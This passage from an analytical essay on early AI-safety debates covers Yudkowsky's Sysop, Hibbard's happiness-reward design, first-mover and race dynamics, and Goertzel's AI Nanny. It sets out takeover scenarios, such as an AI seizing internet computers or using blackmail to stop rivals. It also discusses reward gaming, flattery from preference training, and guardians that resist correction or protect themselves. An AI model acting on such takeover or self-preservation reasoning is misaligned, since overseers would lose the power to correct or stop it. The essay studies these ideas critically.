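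It also matters whether *p* stays the same. Builders might learn from earlier projects, which would make later superintelligences safer. But if cheaper computers let less skilled people build an AI, as Yudkowsky's argument about computing power suggests, later superintelligences would be more dangerous.

The formula also leaves out the good superintelligences, who would have good reason to stop an aggressor. If they defeat nine out of ten aggressors, *p* falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of disaster still reaches 63 per cent after 1,000 arrivals. A coalition of fixed strength therefore only delays the disaster. The total risk can stay low if the coalition grows stronger with each new member. For example, if the chance of a successful attack is 1 per cent for the first arrival, a quarter of 1 per cent for the second, a ninth of 1 per cent for the third and so on, the total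 risk stays below 1.7 per cent however many arrive.

Yudkowsky told designers to assume that one hostile AI among millions could severely damage humanity, and not to rely on hostile AIs needing a majority. This is sensible caution in designing an AI, but it is not evidence that a coalition would fail.

Whether it would fail depends largely on the offence-defence balance. Yudkowsky noted that weapons had outpaced defences in the twentieth century, since no shield could withstand a direct hit by a nuclear weapon. But he thought that at the limits of technology the balance "could go either way". His two reasons cover both possibilities, because one aggressor can destroy everyone if attack is stronger, and nobody can rescue the victims in a hell polis if defence is stronger.

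In an intermediate case, a polis could hold out against any single attacker but not against all the others together. An aggressor could not conquer its neighbours one by one, and torturers could not keep a united coalition out. Such a world might manage without a Sysop if the others noticed what was happening and agreed to act.

A Sysop could also be hostile, and everyone's safety would depend on it. If it has the same 1 per cent chance of being hostile as any other superintelligence, relying on it is much safer than waiting for 100 others. But it would have to stay friendly for as long as there were people to protect. In March 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a participant in the discussions, worried that it might "mutate" over such a long time. He suggested that people might program it to shut down eventually. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, rejected this suggestion because a Sysop would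 be a Friendly superintelligence making its own decisions. But the same formula applies to the risk of a Sysop going wrong over time, with years in place of superintelligences. If that risk is one in 10,000 each year, the chance that it goes wrong within 10,000 years is 63 per cent.

Yudkowsky thought that a single mind could be at least as trustworthy as a group. Groups of humans are often more reliable than individuals because people see through each other's excuses more easily than their own. He expected a well-designed AI not to make excuses. He compared humans to Lego bricks, which have to be snapped together to make the desired shape, and AI to clay.

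A mailing-list message of May 2004, *Re: One or more AIs??*, supports a similar view with a calculation about messengers. Each messenger has several parts, and the message is lost if any part fails. Two messengers who merge have a spare for every part. If there are three parts, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, one messenger gets through 73 per cent of the time, at least one of two separate messengers 93 per cent, and the merged messenger 97 per cent. The calculation assumes that the spares fail independently, as they might when hardware breaks. A mistaken idea of what is good would probably be present in both copies, and then merging would not help.

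### A prediction, not a plan

In Yudkowsky's design, a Sysop was only a possible means to the AI's supergoal, and the AI would drop the idea if it turned out to do more harm than good. He did not think programmers should decide to create one. He listed several possible reasons against a Sysop. For example, relying on any one mind might be unsafe, or people might hate living under a Sysop so much that their frustration outweighed the suffering in hell polises. If somebody showed that the two problems did not exist, or that a Sysop would not solve them, he would no longer expect one.

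Yudkowsky's readers often missed that the Sysop was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", as he put it in *Re: The Politics of Dancing* in December 2001. The first Friendly superintelligence might or might not carry it out, and the idea was mainly useful in discussion for showing that the dangers of unrestricted technology had at least one answer. In another message in the thread, he insisted in capital letters that the Sysop had nothing to do with Friendly AI or with the institute, and said he had given up on the idea because he could not get a substantial minority of people to understand it.

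Leaving the decision to the AI protects against the programmers misjudging whether a Sysop is needed, since a superintelligence would know far more than they do about the question. It also means the public could not vote on the matter, so someone who dislikes the Sysop has to hope the AI will agree with them. A defender of the idea in the August 2001 thread similarly appealed to the AI's judgement, arguing that a Friendly AI could change its mind if the scheme failed or it found a better one.

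### Ten rivals but not a hundred

All this depends on a Friendly AI coming first. Yudkowsky expected that making an AI friendly would take great understanding but not much extra work. He predicted that a project would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on friendliness. A rival that skipped the work on friendliness would save at most 10 per cent of the programming, and differences in funding or talent could easily outweigh that. On this estimate, the second condition, arriving in time, would not conflict much with the first.

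Yudkowsky made an exception for a world in which computing power was so cheap that people could build an AI by directed evolution, which means letting programs vary and keeping the ones that perform best. Evolution would produce an AI quickly but make its goals harder to control, so most of the programmers' remaining work would be making it friendly. A project that skipped that work would win. In that world, he thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

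The chance that no project cheats falls quickly as the number of projects grows. If each project independently has, for illustration, a 5 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that none cheats is 60 per cent with ten projects and 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

Speed would matter even without evolution. The counter of self-improvements would make the AI pause while its programmers caught up. Yudkowsky wanted any such pause to be short compared with the gaps between projects, so that a careless rival could not overtake a careful one. A project with a narrow lead would therefore have to check its AI in a hurry, when a mistake would do the most harm.

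If uploads or a better AI might become available later, he thought the builders should launch an imperfect Friendly AI only if the danger of some other disaster in the meantime was much greater than the risk they would avoid by waiting. The same reasoning led him to want AI before nanotechnology. The rule is reasonable, but the people applying it would be those who had built the AI and most wanted to launch it.

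Yudkowsky did not want governments to make the decision. Bill Joy had written that "we" should give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. Like Vinge, he expected a ban to hand the lead to others, who he thought would care less about friendliness. He was nearly as hostile to regulation. He thought legislators would probably demand unbreakable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and that such rules would not work. He did not believe that anyone, even with a correct theory, could write a law that guaranteed a friendly result and that a court could check. He preferred to trust the researchers on the most advanced projects, since they would tend to be the brightest.

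### Hibbard's case for public control

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error, because history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He also thought that Yudkowsky was trusting the wrong individuals. Researchers might come up with the crucial ideas on $5,000 computers, but the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by companies and governments. Companies would design their AIs to pursue profit, and governments would design theirs to pursue political or military power. He argued that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make them build AI that served everyone. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, as agencies already do for cars and household chemicals.

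Hibbard also saw a loophole in the design. Yudkowsky ultimately defined friendliness by what human minds have in common, and only a superintelligence with detailed knowledge of most people could work that out. Until then, the AI would depend on what its programmers told it. Hibbard argued that the guidelines used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without any strict standard, so a wealthy organisation could follow them and still teach its AI to serve the organisation's interests.

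Hibbard was largely right about who would build advanced AI. Companies with enormous data centres now lead the field, and the Singularity Institute never built an AI. His argument is weaker on what governments should require. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a good outcome. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, admitted that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, not on confidence that regulation would work. He later posted a draft.

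When the argument turned to democracy, Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute. Hibbard was asking whose interests an AI would serve, and Yudkowsky was asking who was competent to design it. A legislature might represent the public faithfully and still pass a useless law, and a brilliant research team might build the AI its employer wanted rather than one that served the public.

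Hibbard's question is hard to avoid for a guardian. A company that sells a dangerous car can lose in court or go out of business, but no court could reach a Sysop once it took control. Any public influence over its goals would have to come before then.

### An AI that learns from human happiness

Hibbard (2001) proposed an alternative design in *Super-intelligent Machines*. He also rejected fixed laws, because he imagined a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. His design built on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to repeat whatever brings it a reward. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then permanently wire that learned ability into much more intelligent machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were not.

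He saw some ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person as a mother values each of her children. He also wanted it to have no values that served its own interests. He expected one or a few such machines to be in close contact with everybody on Earth, so his design would concentrate great power. He wanted the law to require the machines to love all humans.

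Yudkowsky objected that the machine would learn to value the signs of happiness. It could produce these with a drug that made everyone euphoric, or by replacing people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. While the machine was weak, making real people happy would be the easiest way to earn its reward, so the design would appear to work until the machine had the power to do something else.

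Hibbard answered that this described a stupid machine. He argued that a baby's love for its mother begins with warmth, milk and smiles, but grows into an understanding of her as a person. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice made him happy, he said, yet he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He believed an intelligent machine would similarly come to connect happiness with family life, health, freedom and friends. Yudkowsky said that if he believed in regulation, he would ban Hibbard's architecture. Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would "ensure safety by eliminating intelligence".

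Hibbard and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2006, after Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the idea contradictory because it required a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that the machine need not be stupid. He gave the possibly apocryphal example of an army neural network that was supposed to recognise tanks in photographs but had learned to recognise cloudy weather instead. The network made no mistake by the standard it had learned, which differed from the programmers'. Making it larger would not have changed that. Programmers would not be giving their code to a superintelligence that could check whether it expressed what they meant, because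 "the AI *is* the code".

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. A superintelligent machine could distinguish a smiley from a person and still make smileys, if its reward system had learned to respond to them. Hibbard's strongest reply was that a good recogniser would not respond to anything so crude. But the smileys are an exaggerated example of a more general problem. The machine would search for whatever scored highest, including things that no human had ever seen and that nobody had used to train the recogniser.

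Hibbard's other complaint was that the chapter criticised an idea he had already replaced. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, quoted his 2004 revision, which lets people keep correcting the machine's previously fixed idea of happiness as the world changes. One process learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. A second process learns how to behave, and is rewarded when those people are happy.

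This revision removes the danger of relying permanently on a recogniser that engineers trained early in the machine's development. Yudkowsky nevertheless saw no relevant difference. The machine could still try to get agreement by means other than being right, such as pressuring people or changing them. The revision is also partly circular, since the beings the machine already counts as human help decide who counts as human. If it ever counted its own mannequins as human, they could outvote everyone else.

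Companies now train chatbots by a method that resembles the revised design. One model learns from people's judgements which answers they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that this model scores highly. Its answers are often helpful, as Hibbard would have expected. They also tend towards flattery, a mild form of what Yudkowsky feared, because people like answers that agree with them.

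Hibbard eventually withdrew the idea in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He still thought the argument about smiling faces was wrong, but he had found what he called the true error, which was that the machine would change people to make them easier to satisfy. Nine years earlier, Yudkowsky had given an example of such a change, a drug that makes everyone euphoric. Yudkowsky had also abandoned his own design long before 2012. In the 2006 exchange, he called *Creating Friendly AI* "a legitimate example of what not to do".

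## Whether the first superintelligence could stop all later ones

Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to stop anyone from building a hostile superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) later examined what would have to be true for a single machine to do this. He had finished a draft by August 2006, and that draft started his second argument with Hibbard.

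### Everyone, a majority or one group

In the chapter, Yudkowsky divided plans for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous plan fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian plan needs action from most members of a large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations. A local plan needs only one group with enough money, talent and determination.

He thought plans that need everyone's cooperation were unworkable, though people kept proposing them. Plans that need a majority sometimes work, but they take decades, and history books mostly record the movements that succeeded. He usually preferred plans that one group can carry out, because raising 100 million dollars is much easier than changing the politics of the whole world. Giving up a technology, as Joy wanted, tends to require everyone. Slowing one down takes a majority, and one group can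 speed one up by itself.

The kind of plan that can work for AI depends on how powerful AIs turn out to be compared with each other and with people. Yudkowsky thought people had no more choice about this than about the speed of light. He described four cases.

| What powerful AIs can do | Who must get AI right |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and a friendly majority of AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority | Most developers |
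| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and one friendly AI, together with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | One group, at any time |
| The first AI past some threshold can exterminate humanity if it is unfriendly, or protect it from later AIs if it is friendly | One group, before anyone else |
| One AI can destroy humanity despite the protection of friendly AIs, and no AI can stop people from building more | Everyone, for ever |

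A guardian would be easiest to accept if one friendly AI could hold off all the others at any time. People could then choose their allies and later take back any power they had given them, provided they could tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones.

Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the first AI past some threshold would determine the outcome for intelligent life from Earth. He called this the first-mover effect. It makes a local plan possible in principle, because someone needs to build a friendly AI only once. But they must succeed on the first attempt, before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard.

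The effect depends on two assumptions: that an unfriendly first AI could exterminate humanity, and that a friendly one could prevent hostile AIs from arising or from doing harm. The second is more demanding, because a protector has to succeed every time. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity would be doomed if AIs could destroy it but not protect it (the last row of the table). He thought this combination unlikely but gave no reason. His earlier observation that weapons tend to outpace defences suggests otherwise, and he repeated it later in the chapter, adding that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests.

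Unlike past defenders, the first superintelligence can act before its enemies have any weapons. Yudkowsky saw little hope for people without such a machine. He complained that most futurists imagine a superhuman AI as an evil genius, who makes a good villain because the hero can still win. He preferred to compare it with a different species. A wolf cannot understand how a gun works or what it takes to make one. He wrote that, by this comparison, the only defence against a hostile AI is not to build it. A guardian could help by preventing anyone else from building a hostile AI, but the comparison gives no hope of building a guardian to rescue people once a hostile superintelligence is at work.

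### How a small lead could become decisive

Yudkowsky's model for a sudden change was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago squash court in December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of *k* new ones. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. He let it run for 28 minutes, enough for about 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

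Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, the process stops after about 1,700 improvements in all, but if each leads to 1.0006 more, it can continue indefinitely. The builders might notice nothing unusual before such a runaway process began, just as Fermi's team had been adding uranium and graphite slowly and steadily.

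The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction shows that gradual work can have a sudden result, but not that each improvement in AI research would keep leading to more than one further improvement (a stable *k* above 1). An AI would probably make the easiest improvements first and then find each further one harder, whereas uranium atoms split in the same way each time.

Yudkowsky's chapter gives three examples of a first mover, which need very different leads:

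- There are few AI projects, and the leader becomes superintelligent within weeks, before any other project reaches the critical point.
- Two AIs are almost level. One learns to predict how proteins fold three days before the other and develops nanotechnology six hours before it, which is long enough to shut its rival down.
- One AI takes over the internet's computers and keeps other AIs out. It then slows or stops their projects through economic power, secret operations or blackmail.

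Yudkowsky's protein example is partly testable. He imagined that an AI able to predict protein folding could design proteins, order the DNA for them by email and trick somebody into mixing the vials that arrived. It might have its first crude nanomachines in about a week. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately. Academics in Seattle had a program nearly as good within eight months, partly because DeepMind had described its methods in public. The lead in one ability crucial to the story therefore lasted only a few months. This does not refute the story, because AlphaFold could not have planned the later steps.

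Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate the chance of a sharp jump in intelligence, but he thought one more likely than not. As in 2001, he wanted designers to prepare for the worst case, because an AI designed to stay friendly through a sudden jump should also stay friendly through slow growth. This is a good argument about how to design an AI, but it works less well as advice on strategy, because a team that expects the winner of the race to decide everything has reason to hurry and to keep its safety research secret. If the jump never comes, the haste and secrecy will have done harm without any benefit.

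### Hanson's case that no project gets far enough ahead

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the first-mover effect in blog posts he exchanged with Yudkowsky in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve each other. It sells almost nothing and keeps the best versions for itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

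The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, so its insight and early start were not enough to pull away from everyone else. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He doubted that a small team of AIs would do any better.

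Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead grows if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if someone can easily seize a valuable resource. It shrinks if competitors buy from each other, use the same standards or find out what the others are doing. He thought such leaks between competitors explained why farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the earliest forms of life, one of which seems to have eliminated all the others. People who fear a single winner should therefore want information to spread.

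Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also said that competitors who see the race as a hunt for the Holy Grail will share less than ordinary companies or scientists do, and that an AI that had seized poorly defended computers could defend them against other AIs. Hanson was not sure what recursivity meant, and did not see why an AI would build on its successes better than a human team with good tools.

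People using Engelbart's tools still had to do the thinking themselves, and they did not become much faster at it. An AI that did the research itself would remove that limit. It could also run as thousands of copies, so the large community that Hanson thought necessary might exist inside one company's data centre. His argument is strongest while people still do most of the research. Even if an AI did the research, though, a rival might steal the AI or learn from its published results.

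### Decisive strategic advantage

A first mover would need what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its owner to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom thought the chance of this depended on how long the leading project takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and on how far behind the next project is.

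Past technology races suggest how far the second project might be behind the first. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. Two projects are unlikely to go through the rise to superintelligence at the same time if it takes days, but several probably will if it takes decades. If it takes months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

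The first superintelligence would also have to use its lead to stop later ones. The United States had a four-year nuclear monopoly and did not use it to stop the Soviet bomb. Bostrom argued that an AI might show less restraint than a government. Governments avoid gambles and have to worry that the officials who carry out a takeover will keep the power for themselves. An AI with a single goal and obedient copies of itself might have neither problem. A benevolent AI built as a guardian, however, might refuse to dominate other countries against their will, which would make its power more acceptable but give its rivals time to catch up.

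Today, an advantage over a nuclear power would be decisive only if it neutralised that country's missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the fear that AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or run an impenetrable missile defence. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that other countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to make any such advantage short-lived. If Fearon is right, a superintelligence might be unable to stop a determined government from building another.

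### Whether friendliness would take too long

A guardian superintelligence has to be built before any other, and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, doubted that Yudkowsky's could be. He said so in September 2008 in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a post about Yudkowsky's realisation that he was not yet ready to build an AI. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a team that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably not build the first AGI.

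Yudkowsky replied that friendliness was not a separate part that a team could add or leave out: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Legg answered that this made matters worse, because one small group would be attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. In 2001 Yudkowsky had estimated that friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming, but that estimate was no longer very reassuring, because he now rejected most known methods as unsafe.

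Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that finishing sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. The researcher Carl Shulman accepted that a project might reasonably take fewer precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but warned that people are biased in how they apply this argument.

A calculation with invented numbers shows where the bias could enter. Let *q* be the chance that a project comes first, *s* the chance that its AI is friendly, and *r* the chance that its rival's AI is friendly. The chance of a good outcome is *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

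| | Careful project (*q* = 20%, *s* = 90%) | Hasty project (*q* = 60%, *s* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's AI has a 10% chance of being friendly | 26% | 34% |
| The rival's AI has a 40% chance of being friendly | 50% | 46% |

Hurrying to beat a rival is better only if the rival is very reckless, not just somewhat careless. The decision therefore depends on how dangerous the rival is, which competitors are badly placed to judge.

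A careful project could also try to gain time by confining its AI, for example without internet access, or through a treaty. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, replied that confinement might only delay the danger, because other teams would probably be close behind the first and might be less cautious. In a summary for the Singularity Institute, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued, much as Vinge had, that AI's competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. They also warned of an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

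But if Legg was right, delay is what a guardian's builders need. Suppose it takes ten years to learn how to make an AI friendly and seven to build a powerful one. A treaty that held for three years would close the gap, even if it then collapsed. Confining one machine helps much less, because the danger returns once a less careful team builds another.

Delay also carries a risk, which Muehlhauser and Bostrom call computing overhang. If computers keep improving while researchers are still looking for the right software, huge amounts of cheap computing power will be available when they find it. Developers could then run so many copies of the AI that the copies would quickly outnumber humans. A treaty that slowed research but not chip manufacturing could therefore make the eventual jump in AI capability larger.

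### What a lead of three months is worth

Bostrom wrote in 2026 that any lead among AI developers is only a few months. How much such a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves and whether each improvement speeds up the next.

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead would have a model that could do tasks about 1.3 times (2^(3/7)) as long as its follower's model could. If the length doubled every three and a half months, the ratio would be about 1.8, so when the leader's model could do 20-hour tasks, the follower's could do 11-hour tasks.

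If progress holds steady at the faster of these rates, the leader stays 1.8 times ahead. That lead might win it many customers, but seems unlikely to let it stop every rival in the world.

The result is different if progress in AI speeds up further progress. Suppose capability grows at a rate proportional to its square, because a more capable AI gets more research done and each piece of research achieves more. Capability at time *t* is then *K*/(*T* − *t*), where *K* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. If a follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader is 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*) times as capable.

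| Time left before *T* | Leader's advantage with steady doubling | Leader's advantage with explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 times | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 1.8 times | 4 times |
| 3 days | 1.8 times | 31 times |

A year before an intelligence explosion, competing projects look closer together than they would if their capabilities doubled at a steady rate. The short lags between projects today are therefore weak evidence against a first-mover effect.

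In reality some limit would end the explosion. A follower on the same path would reach that limit three months after the leader and catch up, unless the leader had used those months to stop it. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 250 years to plan how to stop the follower, but only three months to build machines, move them and deal with armed governments.

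The evidence is mixed on which kind of progress is under way. METR saw signs that task lengths grew faster in 2024 than in earlier years, which would be faster than steady doubling. Larger investments could explain this without any feedback loop. But Rendall and colleagues think early stages of such a loop may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering.

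Leaks can also shrink a lead, as Hanson argued. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the US lead over China in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. If the computing power used for AI grows fourfold a year, a tenfold advantage is worth about 20 months. The real lead is shorter if Chinese developers can make up part of the difference through their own ideas, published research and what they learn from American models.

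### Arguments for and against racing

Governments have a reason to race if they believe that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this belief the "dominance doctrine" in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump expressing the same belief: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

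The case for racing is that somebody will win, and that a rival's victory would be worse than the added risk of an accident. The earlier table supports this if the rival is very reckless and does not speed up in response, but rivals usually do. Suppose both sides hurry, and the first project's chance of winning stays at 20 per cent. If its chance of building a friendly AI falls from 90 to 50 per cent and its rival's falls from 10 to 5, the chance of a good outcome falls from 26 to 14 per cent.

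*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that advocates of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) adds that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. A country has an interest in racing only if it can control what it builds, because otherwise the machine wins, whichever country built it.

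Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race: losing control, losing to the rival anyway, and causing a war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a conflict. A country that feared it was about to fall behind permanently might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, but they warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

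The builders of a guardian also risk attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Rival states, like de Garis's Terrans, would have the same reason to attack a guardian's builders, because they could not check the builders' promises. The more widely governments believe in the first-mover effect, the more likely they are to interfere with anyone trying to build the first superintelligence.

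Alexander argues that safety work has too little effect on the race with China to matter. In Strange Loop Canon's summary of his figures, safety regulations add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. If computing power grows fourfold a year, losing 2 per cent of it sets a developer back by about five days. This is a strong reply to people who want to abolish safety tests to win the race, but those tests only look for dangerous behaviour in a finished model. Legg was writing about making a superintelligence reliably friendly, which is much harder. If that takes years longer than building one, a lead of a few months is far too short.

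## Guardians with a limited task, and why the original proposers gave up the plan

If making a superintelligence reliably friendly takes years longer than building one, a guardian that needs less friendliness might be ready sooner. In 2011 Ben Goertzel, a researcher who was trying to build general AI, proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman machine that would police dangerous technology for a fixed term. Yudkowsky later narrowed the task further, to a single action. The institute he had co-founded to build a Friendly AI has since given up on building a guardian and now campaigns for an international halt.

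### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, thought that a Friendly AI of Yudkowsky's kind would be the best of both worlds, but that nobody had any idea how to make one. He based his alternative on five premises:

1. People cannot halt the progress of technology.
2. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
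3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably lead to a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

The Nanny would be connected to surveillance systems all over the world and would control a huge force of robots. Its programmers would give it these instructions:

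- Do not change your goals or quickly raise your own intelligence.
- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- Prevent any technology that would threaten your ability to do your job.
- Do nothing that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- Listen when thoughtful people suggest that you are misinterpreting your goals.
- Hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

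Goertzel chose 200 years only for convenience. The fixed term limits the danger that a guardian will go wrong over time, which had worried critics of the Sysop. If the chance of going wrong is one in 1,000 each year, the total risk over 200 years is 18 per cent. But Goertzel suggested relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries if people had still not solved the hard problems, which would raise the total risk to 33 per cent.

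The handover is also difficult. The Nanny must block technologies that threaten its work, and a more intelligent AI would threaten it most, yet somebody has to develop such an AI to take over from the Nanny. Somebody must also judge whether that AI is safe, which is the original problem of friendliness. Goertzel's plan depends on people solving that problem during 200 years of stability.

The phrase "mildly superhuman" understates how intelligent Goertzel wanted the Nanny to be, which was about as far above humans as humans are above apes. He used this gap to explain how the Nanny would spot anyone building a rival, comparing it to a bright, friendly person supervising a room full of chimps. But the chimps could not overrule their supervisor, so the gap that helps the Nanny meet the third condition, stopping rivals, also makes it very hard for humans to correct.

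Goertzel developed the idea in a 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people, or AIs of human ability, choose not to create one. Goertzel offered the Nanny as a plausible form that choice could take. The paper also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently, which would violate his fifth premise.

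### Goertzel's replies to his critics

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, according to *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong. Goertzel had already heard a stronger claim, that the Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI, and found it "wholly implausible". The Nanny's builders would avoid one problem, because a Friendly AI has to keep its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself, whereas the Nanny would stay much as they made it. But they would still have to give it the right goals at the start, which is hardly easier for a machine that will run the world for 200 years than for one that will run it for ever.

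Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the goals precisely. The Nanny was supposed to listen to people who thought it had misinterpreted its goals, but it might misinterpret that instruction too. He answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch.

Goertzel was less convincing about self-preservation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would try to acquire resources and protect itself. Goertzel replied that this applied mainly to AIs competing with rivals of roughly equal power, and the Nanny would have none. But a machine with any long-term goal has a reason to stay switched on even without rivals, because it can't achieve the goal if it is switched off. Goertzel would also have instructed the Nanny to prevent threats to its work, which would strengthen that reason.

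Other critics asked who would install the Nanny, and whether its builders might secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel thought the builders would be too afraid to do this, because anyone who suspected a secret password might capture and torture them to get it. But outsiders could suspect a password even if none existed, so honest builders would face the same danger. His better suggestion was an open, international and democratic project.

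Such a project conflicts with his first premise. He expected governments to cooperate more once they understood the dangers, perhaps enough to put one machine in charge of the world. Governments that could agree on that could probably also agree to limit dangerous research. Goertzel could answer that installing a Nanny takes one agreement, whereas a ban needs every country to keep complying for decades. Even so, governments are unlikely to find it easier to give up their sovereignty than to restrict one industry.

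One reader doubted that the Nanny would arrive in time, since other teams would be building general AI while Goertzel's was still working on the Nanny. Goertzel thought a determined effort could produce one in a couple of decades. He also expected the first advanced AI to have explicitly written goals, as his own designs did. He conceded that building a Nanny might be harder if AI imitated the brain and its designers only weakly understood how it worked. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data. Their designers understand them only weakly, even though they are not copies of brains, and this undermines his fourth premise.

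Goertzel agreed with critics that the whole idea was odious. He said he hated bosses and bureaucracies, but that people still needed government even though it was odious too. He asked anyone who objected to suggest a less odious alternative that was at least moderately realistic.

### From a permanent guardian to a pivotal act

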